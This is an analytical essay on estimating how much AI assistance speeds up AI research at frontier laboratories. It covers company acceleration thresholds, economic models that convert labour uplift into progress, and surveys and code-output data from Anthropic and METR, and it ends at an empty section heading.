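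A hypothetical laboratory's score on a capabilities index rose by 10 points a year from 2022 to 2024, its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. The score now rises by 18 points a year, but would rise by only 8 without AI's research help because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Compared with 2024, AI gives each researcher as much extra help as a capable mid-career engineer would, but no AI system is a superhuman research scientist.

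| Threshold | Requirement | The laboratory's result | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | An engineer's worth of help for each researcher, compared with 2024 | An engineer's worth | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | 5x the pace of 2024 | 18/10 = 1.8x | No |
| Anthropic, expected rate | 2x the rate expected without significant AI help | 18/8 = 2.25x | Yes |
| Anthropic, observed rate | 2x the fastest earlier rate | 18/10 = 1.8x | No |
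| Google | "Substantially" faster than historical rates | 1.8x, if the earlier pace counts as historical | Probably |

The laboratory has crossed OpenAI's High threshold and probably Google's. It hasn't crossed Anthropic's, which requires both doublings.

If the score instead rose by 21 points a year, and would still rise by 8 without AI, the laboratory would cross Anthropic's threshold as well, because progress would be 2.6 times the rate expected without AI and 2.1 times the earlier pace. But if the laboratory had also bought so many chips that the score would rise by 15 points a year without AI, progress would still be 2.1 times the earlier pace but only 1.4 times the expected rate, so the laboratory would not cross the threshold. In every case, progress would be far below OpenAI's Critical level, which requires 50 points a year.

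The three companies' thresholds for full automation of research need no reference year. Anthropic's applies if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Google's applies if a model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A laboratory could cross an acceleration threshold long before it crossed a full-automation threshold.

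### How a reference year ages

Lifland's argument from memory was stronger in 2025, when AI from 2023 was about two years old and many researchers could probably recall what it did for them. Now, at the end of 2026, they have to think back three years, through several generations of much better tools. They may judge the old tools by today's standards and forget how useful they seemed at the time, which would inflate the multiplier.

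The leading laboratories have grown so quickly that many current staff have no memory of working there in 2024. If a company's staff doubled in each of the next two years, at most a quarter of its present employees worked there at the end of 2024. This is a problem for OpenAI's High threshold, which applies to every researcher but refers to "those researchers' 2024 baseline", because someone who was still a student in 2024 has no such baseline. OpenAI could use a typical 2024 researcher instead, but it would then be comparing different people.

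Companies also withdraw old models that few customers use. A developer that has kept a model's weights can bring it back, but outside researchers usually can't. Even with the old model restored, the test wouldn't recreate the working conditions of 2024. Researchers who now hand whole tasks to AI agents may be out of practice at working with an assistant that completes a few lines at a time, and much of the code they work on may be AI-written. Trials that compare two model generations face the same limits if the older model is from too long ago.

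A no-AI baseline holds up better over time in one respect, because researchers can always switch the tools off, although they may be out of practice at working without them. Records of past progress hold up even better, since the 20 weeks between o1 and o3 will not change. But it is harder to decide what counts as an equivalent step today, because the models are much stronger and the old tests may be too easy to tell them apart.

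*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a rule that needs no reference year. OpenAI would halt once an independent body found that a model's time horizon, as METR measures it, had passed two months. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. This rule would not depend on anyone's memory of 2024, but it doesn't measure how much a model speeds up research. A laboratory short of compute for experiments might have a model with a time horizon above two months and still see little acceleration in its research.

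The other option is to move the reference year forward regularly, but the headline figure then no longer shows the cumulative gain. If each year's AI makes progress 1.3 times as fast as the previous year's, the reported figure will be 1.3x every year, while the total after three years is 1.3³, or about 2.2x. Multiplying the annual figures gives the total but compounds their errors. If each figure is 10% too high, the three-year total is about 33% too high. Statisticians who maintain price indices have a similar problem when they replace an old basket of goods, and they usually link the two series by pricing both baskets for the same period. A laboratory could do the same by testing the old and new reference models with the same staff and compute before it retires the old one.

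## From faster research labour to faster progress

Greenblatt's indifference test for researcher uplift asks how much faster a company's staff would have to work for the company to be equally willing to give up all its AI assistance in exchange. At an uplift of 4x, staff would do four hours of work in every hour without burning out, and they would be faster at meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Cotra pictures a 10x uplift as a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside.

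Having staff who work four times as fast is much better than having four times as many staff. Writing for Redwood Research, Greenblatt calls faster staff "serial" acceleration and extra staff "parallel" acceleration. Extra people have to divide the work, keep each other informed, and often wait for a colleague's result. Economists commonly treat n times the staff as equivalent to n^λ times the speed, with λ below 1. In the discussion under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post by Greenblatt and Lifland, the lowest value anyone proposed was 0.4. At that value, four times the staff are equivalent to 1.7x the speed, and a company would need 32 times the staff to match a 4x speed-up. At 0.7, it would need about seven times the staff.

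Greenblatt also distinguishes uplift from two figures that are easier to collect. The first is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Suppose a researcher used AI to make twenty charts in one day, and making them by hand would have taken four. The first figure would be 4x, but the uplift is lower because without AI the researcher would have made only the three charts that mattered. The second is the share of work that AI does. If AI writes 90% of the code and coding used to fill a third of the week, even instant coding would make staff only 1.5 times as fast.

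### Converting labour into progress

The trade changes only how fast people work. The company has the same number of employees, the same chips and the same amount of calendar time, so experiments take as long as before and progress speeds up by less than labour does.

Greenblatt's rough formula for this is

progress multiplier = L^0.55 × E^0.45,

where L is the speed of labour and E is experiment compute, both relative to the baseline. The exponents add up to 1 because a company whose staff and experiments both ran X times as fast would make progress X times as fast. With compute unchanged, E is 1 and drops out. Doubling the rate of algorithmic progress then takes 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x labour.

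Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Faster researchers don't make training runs larger, so if P is the multiplier on algorithmic progress, overall acceleration is 2/3 × P + 1/3. Reaching 2x overall requires a P of 2.5, which takes 5.3x research labour.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.3 or 0.7 for labour "somewhat plausible". The results differ a lot:

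| Labour exponent | Progress multiplier from 4x labour | Labour needed for 2x algorithmic progress | Labour needed for 2x overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 10x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 2.1x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

Anthropic's conversion is more pessimistic than any of these. According to Greenblatt, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40x if the observed uplift was the 4x from its staff survey. In the formula above, that would require a labour exponent of about 0.25. Greenblatt doubts this estimate and understands the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x.

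We can check the exponents against how companies divide their spending. Cunningham and colleagues show that a company minimising its costs spends on each input in proportion to how much a 1% increase in that input raises output. If 1% more compute helped twice as much as 1% more staff and the company spent equally on both, it could raise output by moving money from salaries to chips. They cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models was researchers' salaries. If compute accounts for the other two thirds, 1% more staff helps half as much as 1% more compute.

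The spending data don't rule out Greenblatt's guess of 0.55 for the labour exponent, although they might seem to favour a value nearer 0.3. Salaries pay for more staff, whereas the 0.55 applies to how fast staff work. If the exponent on compute is 0.45, the exponent on staff numbers should be half that, about 0.23. This is compatible with an exponent of 0.55 on speed if λ is 0.23/0.55, or about 0.4, the harshest penalty discussed above. The check is loose, because the estimate covers training costs and not all research spending, and a company may misjudge what its inputs are worth.

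Greenblatt's guess used to be higher. In an earlier post, *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, he compared the compute bottleneck to tax brackets, with each further doubling of labour speed losing a larger share of its benefit. His figures there imply that 10x labour would speed up algorithmic progress about 6.5 times, while his newer formula gives 3.5. The resulting overall acceleration fell less, from 3.2x to 2.7x, because he also raised the share of progress he attributes to algorithms from two fifths to two thirds.

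The conversion explains why Lifland and colleagues insist that a 1.7x acceleration of overall progress matters much more than making employees 1.7x more productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 1.7x acceleration requires about 3.7 times as much labour, while making employees 1.7x more productive speeds up overall progress by only about 1.2x.

### Holding compute fixed

AI assistants use chips that could otherwise run experiments, so a baseline laboratory with the same chips and no assistants can run more experiments. Suppose the assistants use 20% of the research compute and give an uplift of 4x. The real laboratory then has only 80% of the baseline's experiment compute, and its progress multiplier is 4^0.55 × 0.8^0.45 = 1.9, compared with 2.1 if the assistants used no compute.

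This correction may once have been negligible. But Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running models to write code) had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows the current share.

A company might also buy more chips because its researchers have become faster. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that each extra chip is more valuable when staff can test more ideas, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as its uplift grew. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the company's acceleration, but Tadepalli, who allows for the extra compute, estimates less than 50%.

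With 4x labour and twice the experiment compute it would otherwise have had, a laboratory makes progress 2.9 times as fast. Labour alone would have given 2.1x. An analyst who overlooked the extra chips and worked backwards from 2.9x would infer a labour uplift of 7x instead of 4x. Isolating the effect of AI's research work requires a baseline laboratory with the same stock of chips as the real one. A baseline with the smaller stock that the laboratory would have bought without AI can be used to measure the broader effect of AI assistance, including its effect on purchases.

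### From a doubling of progress back to labour

Cotra runs the conversion in the opposite direction. She starts with a rough doubling in the pace of Anthropic's capabilities progress and asks how much faster its researchers must be working.

Cotra reasons that if training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by perhaps 2.5x to 3x. The size of this speedup depends on how much of normal progress comes from algorithms. If that share is s, doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithmic progress to be 1 + 1/s times as fast, which is 2.5x for a share of two thirds and 3x for a share of one half. She then widens the range to 2x to 3x because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

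To infer the labour speed-up from algorithmic progress, she assumes labour and experiment compute matter equally, which means an exponent of 0.5 for each. The labour speed-up is then the square of the progress multiplier, or 4x to 9x. Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 would give 3.5x to 7.4x, and 0.3 would give 10x to 39x. The choice of exponent affects the answer more than any other assumption in the chain, and there is little direct evidence for any particular value.

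Cotra's last step raises the estimate to perhaps 10x, because a laboratory that moves faster also uses up the easier ideas faster. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute offset the rising difficulty and kept progress steady. A faster pace requires research effort to grow faster than hiring allows, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain that pace.

In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which suggests that a laboratory with three times the efficiency needs about three times the effort to keep improving at the same rate. Suppose an uplift of 6.25x makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. After two months the laboratory has made five months' worth of progress, so it is three months ahead of schedule and its efficiency is 3^(1/4), or 1.32, times what it would have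 been. To keep progressing 2.5 times as fast, it needs 1.32 times the research effort, which takes 1.32² = 1.73 times the labour with an exponent of 0.5. The required uplift rises to 6.25 × 1.73 = 10.8x, close to Cotra's figure.

After six months at that pace, the required uplift would be about 32x, and after a year about 170x. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12x. If AI has been driving the faster pace for much longer than two months, new ideas must be getting harder to find at a slower rate than this calibration implies, or something else must have helped. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks part of the recent speed-up came from progress having become easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Cotra calls the 10x very uncertain, and it is the least certain number in her calculation.

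### If labour and compute are strong complements

Greenblatt's formula is an example of what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. In such a function, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. A more general version, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, lets the ease of substitution vary:

progress multiplier = [a × L^r + (1 − a) × E^r]^(1/r).

Here a is the weight on labour, and r sets how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r). As r approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the function becomes L^a × E^(1−a), which is Greenblatt's formula when a is 0.55. When r is negative, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements, like cooks and ovens. As σ approaches 0, progress depends only on whichever input is scarcer.

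Complements impose a ceiling. If compute stays fixed while labour grows without limit, the multiplier approaches (1 − a)^(1/r) and never passes it. With a = 0.55, the multipliers are:

| Labour speed-up | σ = 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10x | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 100x | 12.6 | 6.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 24 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

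If σ were 0.5, no amount of labour could double overall progress, because when algorithms supply two thirds of progress, doubling the total requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of at least 2.5. Davidson makes the same argument qualitatively. On a strong bottleneck view, faster labour should have made little difference while compute kept growing at its old rate, yet progress roughly doubled. He concludes that the strong bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse are wrong. This conclusion depends on compute having grown at its old rate, which Tadepalli disputes. If experiment compute did grow faster, the same acceleration is compatible with a lower σ.

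Davidson has always found it more plausible that compute would become a bottleneck later. The table shows why present data can't settle whether it will. At 4x labour, a σ of 0.8 gives almost the same multiplier as Greenblatt's formula, but at 100x it gives about half as much. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases below about 30x.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about a case far beyond that range. In March 2024, the interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said their experiments were already queued for compute. The researchers' estimates of overall acceleration ranged from 2x to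 20x.

That range covers almost the whole disagreement about substitution. With λ at 0.4, thirty copies running at 30 times the speed amount to about 117 times the labour. The resulting overall acceleration is 1.8x with a σ of 0.5, 9.5x with Greenblatt's formula, and 19x with a labour exponent of 0.7. The researchers were also considering periods of three to thirty years, so their answers presumably allow for ideas getting harder to find.

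Attempts to measure σ directly have made little progress. Cunningham and colleagues describe the one estimate they cite for AI research, by Whitfill and Wu, as inconclusive. The ideal experiment would give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If labour and compute substitute for each other as in Greenblatt's formula, the product of the first two answers should equal the third. If they are strong complements, the product will be smaller than the third. For example, answers of 1.1x, 1.1x and 2x would mean that adding either input helps little without adding the other.

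### The slow corporation

Most people have no intuition about research at fifty times human speed. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations* post therefore starts from the opposite case, a company whose researchers have far less time than real ones. It compares three imaginary companies with the same total compute, measured in years of running time on H100s, a widely used AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
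|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience one calendar year as 50. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also bring a speed-up of at least about 10x. The post's best guess is around 20x. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to struggle badly but AutomatedCorp to gain little has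 to explain why the two steps would have such different effects.

Greenblatt's formula treats the two steps alike. With the post's penalties for extra staff and no adjustment for staff quality, each step multiplies effective labour by about 155 to 160 and progress by about 16. Strong complements do produce the difference between the steps requested in the post. With σ at 0.5, SlowCorp would progress about 85 times more slowly than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp would be only 2.2 times as fast. The post compares this to growing wheat, where a farm with a hundredth of its water would produce far less but a hundred times as much water would barely increase the harvest.

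The post replies that extra labour is unlikely to suddenly stop helping at exactly today's ratio of labour to compute. The computing power used in AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, and progress didn't stall for lack of people to use it. Researchers who thought 50 times more slowly than we do could make the same argument, and they would be wrong to expect no benefit from thinking at our speed.

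One commenter replied that compute may limit progress more than this history suggests, because the scarce input is experiments near the size of the largest training runs, rather than compute overall. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments has risen by far less than seven orders of magnitude. The past therefore can't show what happens when research labour grows much faster than the number of these experiments. The commenter doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have produced reasoning models or tool use, since such small models can't learn those skills. Another commenter guessed that developers typically validate new training methods using at least a hundredth of the final run's compute.

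The post's defender suggested that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller model. It might use 1,000 times less training compute, a loss equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress, and in return run many experiments near its new target size. The first commenter found this plausible. But it is a partial concession, because a company that has to shrink its best model to use its researchers is short of compute. Its net speed-up would depend on how quickly it made up those four years.

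Gains that grow with scale, like the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs, could tighten the constraint too, because a company can't get them without larger training runs. Davidson (2026) agrees in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that such gains count against a rapid feedback loop with fixed compute. He expects the effect to be small because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, which leaves little time for growth in scale to inflate the figures.

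In a different reply, a commenter disputes the intuition about SlowCorp, which has 625,000 H100s per researcher, more than anyone today knows how to use. If labour had always been that scarce, researchers would have automated their experiments and made training runs far more parallel. SlowCorp would then be slower than NormalCorp but not helpless. We imagine it failing partly because we place it in a field whose methods were developed for a different ratio of compute to researchers. AutomatedCorp would not have this problem, because it would have decades of working time to adapt. When the commenter imagined a properly adapted SlowCorp, they had no intuition about it at all.

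This objection seems right, and it weakens the thought experiment as evidence for any particular number. But a forecaster who expects little from AutomatedCorp still has to explain why compute limits progress at about today's ratio. The best candidate so far is the shortage of near-frontier experiments.

### Removing AI now and never having had it

"The same laboratory without AI" can mean a laboratory that loses its AI assistants today but keeps every method they helped it find, or one that never had assistants and also lacks those methods. Researchers often switch between these baselines in their estimates without saying so.

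Suppose AI assistance has doubled a laboratory's rate of algorithmic progress for the past year. The laboratory has made as much progress in that year as it would have made in 24 months at the baseline pace, while a version of it that never had AI has made 12 months' worth. All versions of the laboratory have the same growing staff and compute. The table shows each version's progress since AI assistance began, in months at the baseline pace.

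| | Today | In 6 months | In 12 months | Gain over the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps AI and its doubled pace | 24 | 36 | 48 | 24 |
| Never had AI | 12 | 18 | 24 | 12 |
| Loses AI today, ideas no harder | 24 | 30 | 36 | 12 |
| Loses AI today, ideas harder | 24 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 5.6 |

If ideas don't get harder, the laboratory that loses AI drops back to the baseline pace and keeps its 12-month lead. The bottom row assumes that once efficiency has tripled, keeping the same pace takes three times the effort. The laboratory is a year ahead of what its staff and chips would normally support, so its pace falls to a third of the baseline when it loses AI. The pace recovers only as staff and compute catch up, and by the end of the year the twin has closed more than half of the gap. The true path probably lies between the bottom two rows, although staff out of practice at working without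 AI would do worse at first.

In the harsher case, the same AI systems make the laboratory progress twice as fast as the twin that never had AI, but six times as fast as it would if it lost AI today. Over the whole coming year, the second ratio is 4.3.

Greenblatt's indifference test removes AI from today's company, so it gives one of the larger figures. So does the progress multiplier in *Takeoff Forecast*, where both laboratories start from the same point. A comparison with an earlier pace, such as METR's, is closer to a comparison with the twin laboratory that never had AI, because the earlier laboratory had not yet used up the ideas that AI helped to find. Cotra's last step converts a comparison with an earlier pace into one that removes AI from today's company. She starts with a doubling relative to the old pace and ends with the uplift that today's staff must be getting on today's harder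 problems.

The right baseline depends on the question, as it does with the teacher models in distillation. A forecast of how much progress would slow if a government banned AI research assistants tomorrow should remove AI from the laboratory as it is now. A measurement of AI's contribution over the past year should use the twin as its baseline, in which case AI accounts for 12 of the 24 months.

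## Estimates from surveys and code output

The easiest way to estimate what researchers would achieve without AI is to ask them. They have to imagine a period of work that never happened, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### Four researchers in late 2024

Before it published *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project asked four researchers at leading AI companies: "What is the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress due to AI assistance?" The baseline was a world with no AI released after 2022, and each researcher answered for their whole company. The median was 1.15x. Lifland later listed five answers, ranging from just over 1.05x to 2x, with a median of 1.2x. With so few respondents, one extra answer can noticeably change the median.

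The respondents may also have estimated how much AI speeds up labour rather than progress. Lifland concluded from their other answers that at least two of them hadn't understood the difference. If someone said 1.2x but was thinking of labour, the progress multiplier under Greenblatt's formula would be only about 1.1x. Lifland would have trusted the figures more if respondents had explained how they converted between the two.

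Lifland also predicted that people outside the leading companies would report larger speedups, because their work depends less on compute and more often starts from scratch. If he is right, larger surveys, which mostly reach such people, would give higher estimates than surveys of staff at the leading companies.

### Speed and value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked them separately about speed (how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful the work was to their team or its leaders).

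METR asked respondents about value in several ways. It asked how many months they would have needed to match the value of their last month's work without AI. It also asked how many copies of themselves, with the same skills and knowledge but no AI, their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value would have remained without AI. The median answers on value ranged from 1.4x to 2x, while the median answer on speed was 3x.

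METR uses the example of an academic's website to show how speed and value can differ. Suppose an academic spends 10% of the week building a small website with AI, and building it by hand would have taken 30 times as long. Even if AI did nothing for the other 90% of the week, the speed figure is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x. But without AI, the academic would have had no website, and the research would have gone on much as before. METR expected many cases like this and was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

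The survey answers were not very consistent. Someone who needs two months without AI to match one month's work with it should produce about half as much value in a month without AI, but the answers to those two questions differed meaningfully. The number of copies should also exceed the number of months, because extra people have to coordinate, but METR found no clear sign of this. Respondents seem to have given a rough impression of AI's usefulness each time rather than estimating the specific quantity each question asked for.

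Some evidence suggests that this impression was too favourable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of the organisation's earlier trial, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed. METR also examined seven people who had given at least two value answers of 10x or more. It could inspect public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

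One weak check gave a more favourable result. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. This is consistent with a large gain in value, although METR points out that employers, not workers, receive most of the benefit.

These questions use a no-AI baseline, but only for one worker. In the question about copies, the replacements have no AI while the rest of the team presumably keeps it. A researcher who is the only one to lose AI can still use tools and results that colleagues produced with it. If the whole company lost AI, those would gradually disappear too, so individual answers may understate the company's loss.

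### Anthropic's staff surveys

AI companies can ask the people whose work matters most how much AI helps them. In Anthropic's 2025 *Claude at Work Survey*, staff could answer the productivity question with "I get less done than before" or choose a band such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time". The word "before" sets the baseline as the employee's past work rather than their present work without AI. An employee who had gained a year of experience might report getting more done even if Claude had contributed nothing.

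Anthropic asked 16 staff how much Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, increased their productivity. Their answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x. In an interview that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the total speedup from coding models at 15% to 20%. If Amodei meant overall progress, his estimate converts under Greenblatt's formula to a researcher uplift of roughly 1.45x to 1.6x, which is closer to the survey median.

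Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also used a staff survey to help argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. In an external review, METR judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It objected to the small sample, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and noted that it had struggled to get calibrated answers to similar questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one, an error that matters more in a small sample.

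METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but based on evidence outside the report, such as its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A survey about whether AI can replace researchers provides little evidence about that possibility.

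Anthropic's next survey had a larger sample. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that technical staff put their productivity uplift "relative to zero AI assistance" at around 4x. The *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026) later explained that this came from an informal Slack poll that 130 people chose to answer. Anthropic asked them how much more they had produced in the past week than they would have without access to any models, counting only core projects that their teams would have pursued with or without AI. It told them that a quick estimate was fine. The options were 1x, 1.25x, 1.5x, 2x, 3x, 5x, 10x and 20x or more.

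Restricting the question to core projects is an improvement, because it should exclude work like the academic's website. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case where this matters. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Counting those four years as saved labour would produce an enormous uplift, but Anthropic would never have assigned an engineer to the task for that long.

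Respondents presumably took "without access to any models" to mean losing their AI assistants, not the models they were studying, so their baseline was probably closer to the limited-AI baseline than the phrase suggests.

The 4x figure is still very imprecise. The options are far apart at the top, so someone who would have said 7x had to choose between 5x and 10x. The Mythos system card describes the 4x as a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very high answers than an ordinary average does. *When AI builds itself* attributes it to the median respondent instead. The geometric mean is the more likely source, because 4x was not one of the options and the median of 130 answers could be 4x only if the two middle answers were 3x and 5x.

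The poll probably overstated the uplift too. Anthropic told people to skip the question if they hadn't made meaningful use of the model, which removed those who had found it least useful. The timing may also have raised the estimates. A commenter under Greenblatt's post observed that people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it has made much faster, and haven't yet noticed which tasks now slow them down. If coding used to take 30 hours of a 40-hour week and is now ten times as fast, the same work takes 13 hours, a gain of about 3x. A researcher still impressed by the faster coding may give a figure closer to 10x.

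Anthropic shared some of these doubts. It did not expect quick answers to yield reliable data, especially since some staff had already moved to different kinds of work when they got weaker models. It thought the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4x. In a separate survey, one of 18 staff thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that the survey's numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with respondents, as they had for the previous model.

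Greenblatt thought the true figure was much lower. In the Redwood Research post about the 4x claim, he guessed an uplift of about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering. He defined uplift by the indifference test, and he doubted that staff who answered a quick poll had such a demanding definition in mind. He also believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about it would put the figure closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

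If Greenblatt accepted the 4x figure, he would shorten his median forecast for AI that can automate coding from four years to about 1.3 years. His own estimate rests on private conversations and his experience with the models, so outsiders can't check it any better than they can check the poll. There are good reasons to expect the true figure to be below 4x, but little evidence of how far below.

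Greenblatt would prefer a survey of employees who understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they aren't a representative sample. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity. Both suggestions seem sensible, because most of the errors described here come from misunderstanding the question, and a larger sample would not correct them.

According to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12x by November 2026. The figure is hard to interpret without a published question or sample size. Under Greenblatt's formula, an actual 12x uplift would make overall progress about 2.9 times as fast, well above the doubling that METR measured against Anthropic's earlier pace. Harder research problems, the reason Cotra raised her own estimate, could explain part of the difference. Staff may also be overestimating, as they probably did in March. The rise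 from 4x to 12x is better evidence that staff find the newer models much more useful than that uplift tripled.

### From merged code to researcher uplift

Records of code output don't rely on anyone's memory or imagination. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged 8 times as much code into the company's shared codebase per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, which it gave as 2024 in one place and 2021–2025 in another. It also said that the daily figure stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025. The baseline is therefore the same whether it covers 2024 alone or all of 2021–2024, but including 2025 would raise it and make the increase look smaller.

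A comparison with the past measures AI's effect only if output would otherwise have stayed the same. The four years without growth make that assumption reasonable. Anthropic nevertheless warned that 8x is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa worked out what an 8x rise in code would mean for researcher uplift. He treats research output as a combination of code and everything else researchers produce, such as ideas, analysis and writing:

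research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β),

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. He sets β at 0.5 and makes the cautious assumption that AI helps only with coding. In this version of the model, researchers keep dividing their time in the same way, so the amount of other work doesn't change. Code rises by a factor of 8, and research output rises by 8^0.5 = 2.83.

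The uplift depends heavily on β. If coding used to take a third of researchers' time, the uplift is exactly 2x, and if it took 70%, the uplift is 4.3x. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, so even this estimate depends on a small informal survey. He says a more thorough analysis should vary β.

The formula also assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. Kwa tried others with a CES function, and the uplift turns out to depend very little on σ, the elasticity of substitution:

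| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Suppose a researcher used to code for 20 hours of a 40-hour week and now produces 8 times as much code. If σ is 0.5, extra code quickly loses its value, so the researcher cuts coding to about 7 hours. Coding must then be 23 times as fast to produce that much code, and most of the benefit comes from the 13 hours freed for other work. If σ is 2, extra code keeps more of its value, so the researcher codes for 33 hours. Coding then needs to be only 4.8 times as fast, and most of the benefit comes from the extra code. The two uplifts are nearly equal, at 2.75x and 2.91x.

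The calculation rules out some values of σ. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions (σ = 0), instant coding would free only the half of the week that coding used to take. Researchers could then double their output of both, but they would have no reason to write 8 times as much code. Kwa thinks coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17% of staff time, which implies a σ of at least 0.5.

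But the rows agree so closely partly by luck. In Kwa's equations, σ has almost no effect on the uplift when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to 8. If code output doubled again to 16x, values of σ between 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts from 3.2x to 4.9x. The method will therefore become less precise as AI writes more code, unless companies also publish how staff divide their time.

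A more serious concern is that a line of code in 2026 may be worth less than a line in 2024. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code than with code where mistakes have serious consequences. Kwa allows for this by assuming a much smaller speedup for high-stakes code, which lowers the estimated uplift to between 2.33x and 2.66x.

AI may also write more lines of code for the same task. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed some tasks with AI and some without, and their code was somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces the 8x to 4.4x. Together with the allowance for high-stakes code, this gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

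He doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and then to 8 times. The newer models don't seem much wordier than the older ones, so most of the later increase should be real.

Other code works but barely matters. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR use AI to build a tool that shows how all of a project's tasks depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check, which nobody would have done by hand. The model already allows for some diminishing returns to extra code, but it assumes that researchers spend their time where it helps research most. They may instead write more code because working with AI is fun.

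Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents alone was probably above 2x, with a central estimate of 2.5x, although some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His strongest argument is that the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as productive, the original 2.83x would rise to 3.2x. But his correction for wordiness alone lowers the estimate to about 2x, before any further discount for code that barely matters. The code figures suggest that Greenblatt's 1.55x is somewhat low, but they don't rule it out.

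### Code written and software shipped

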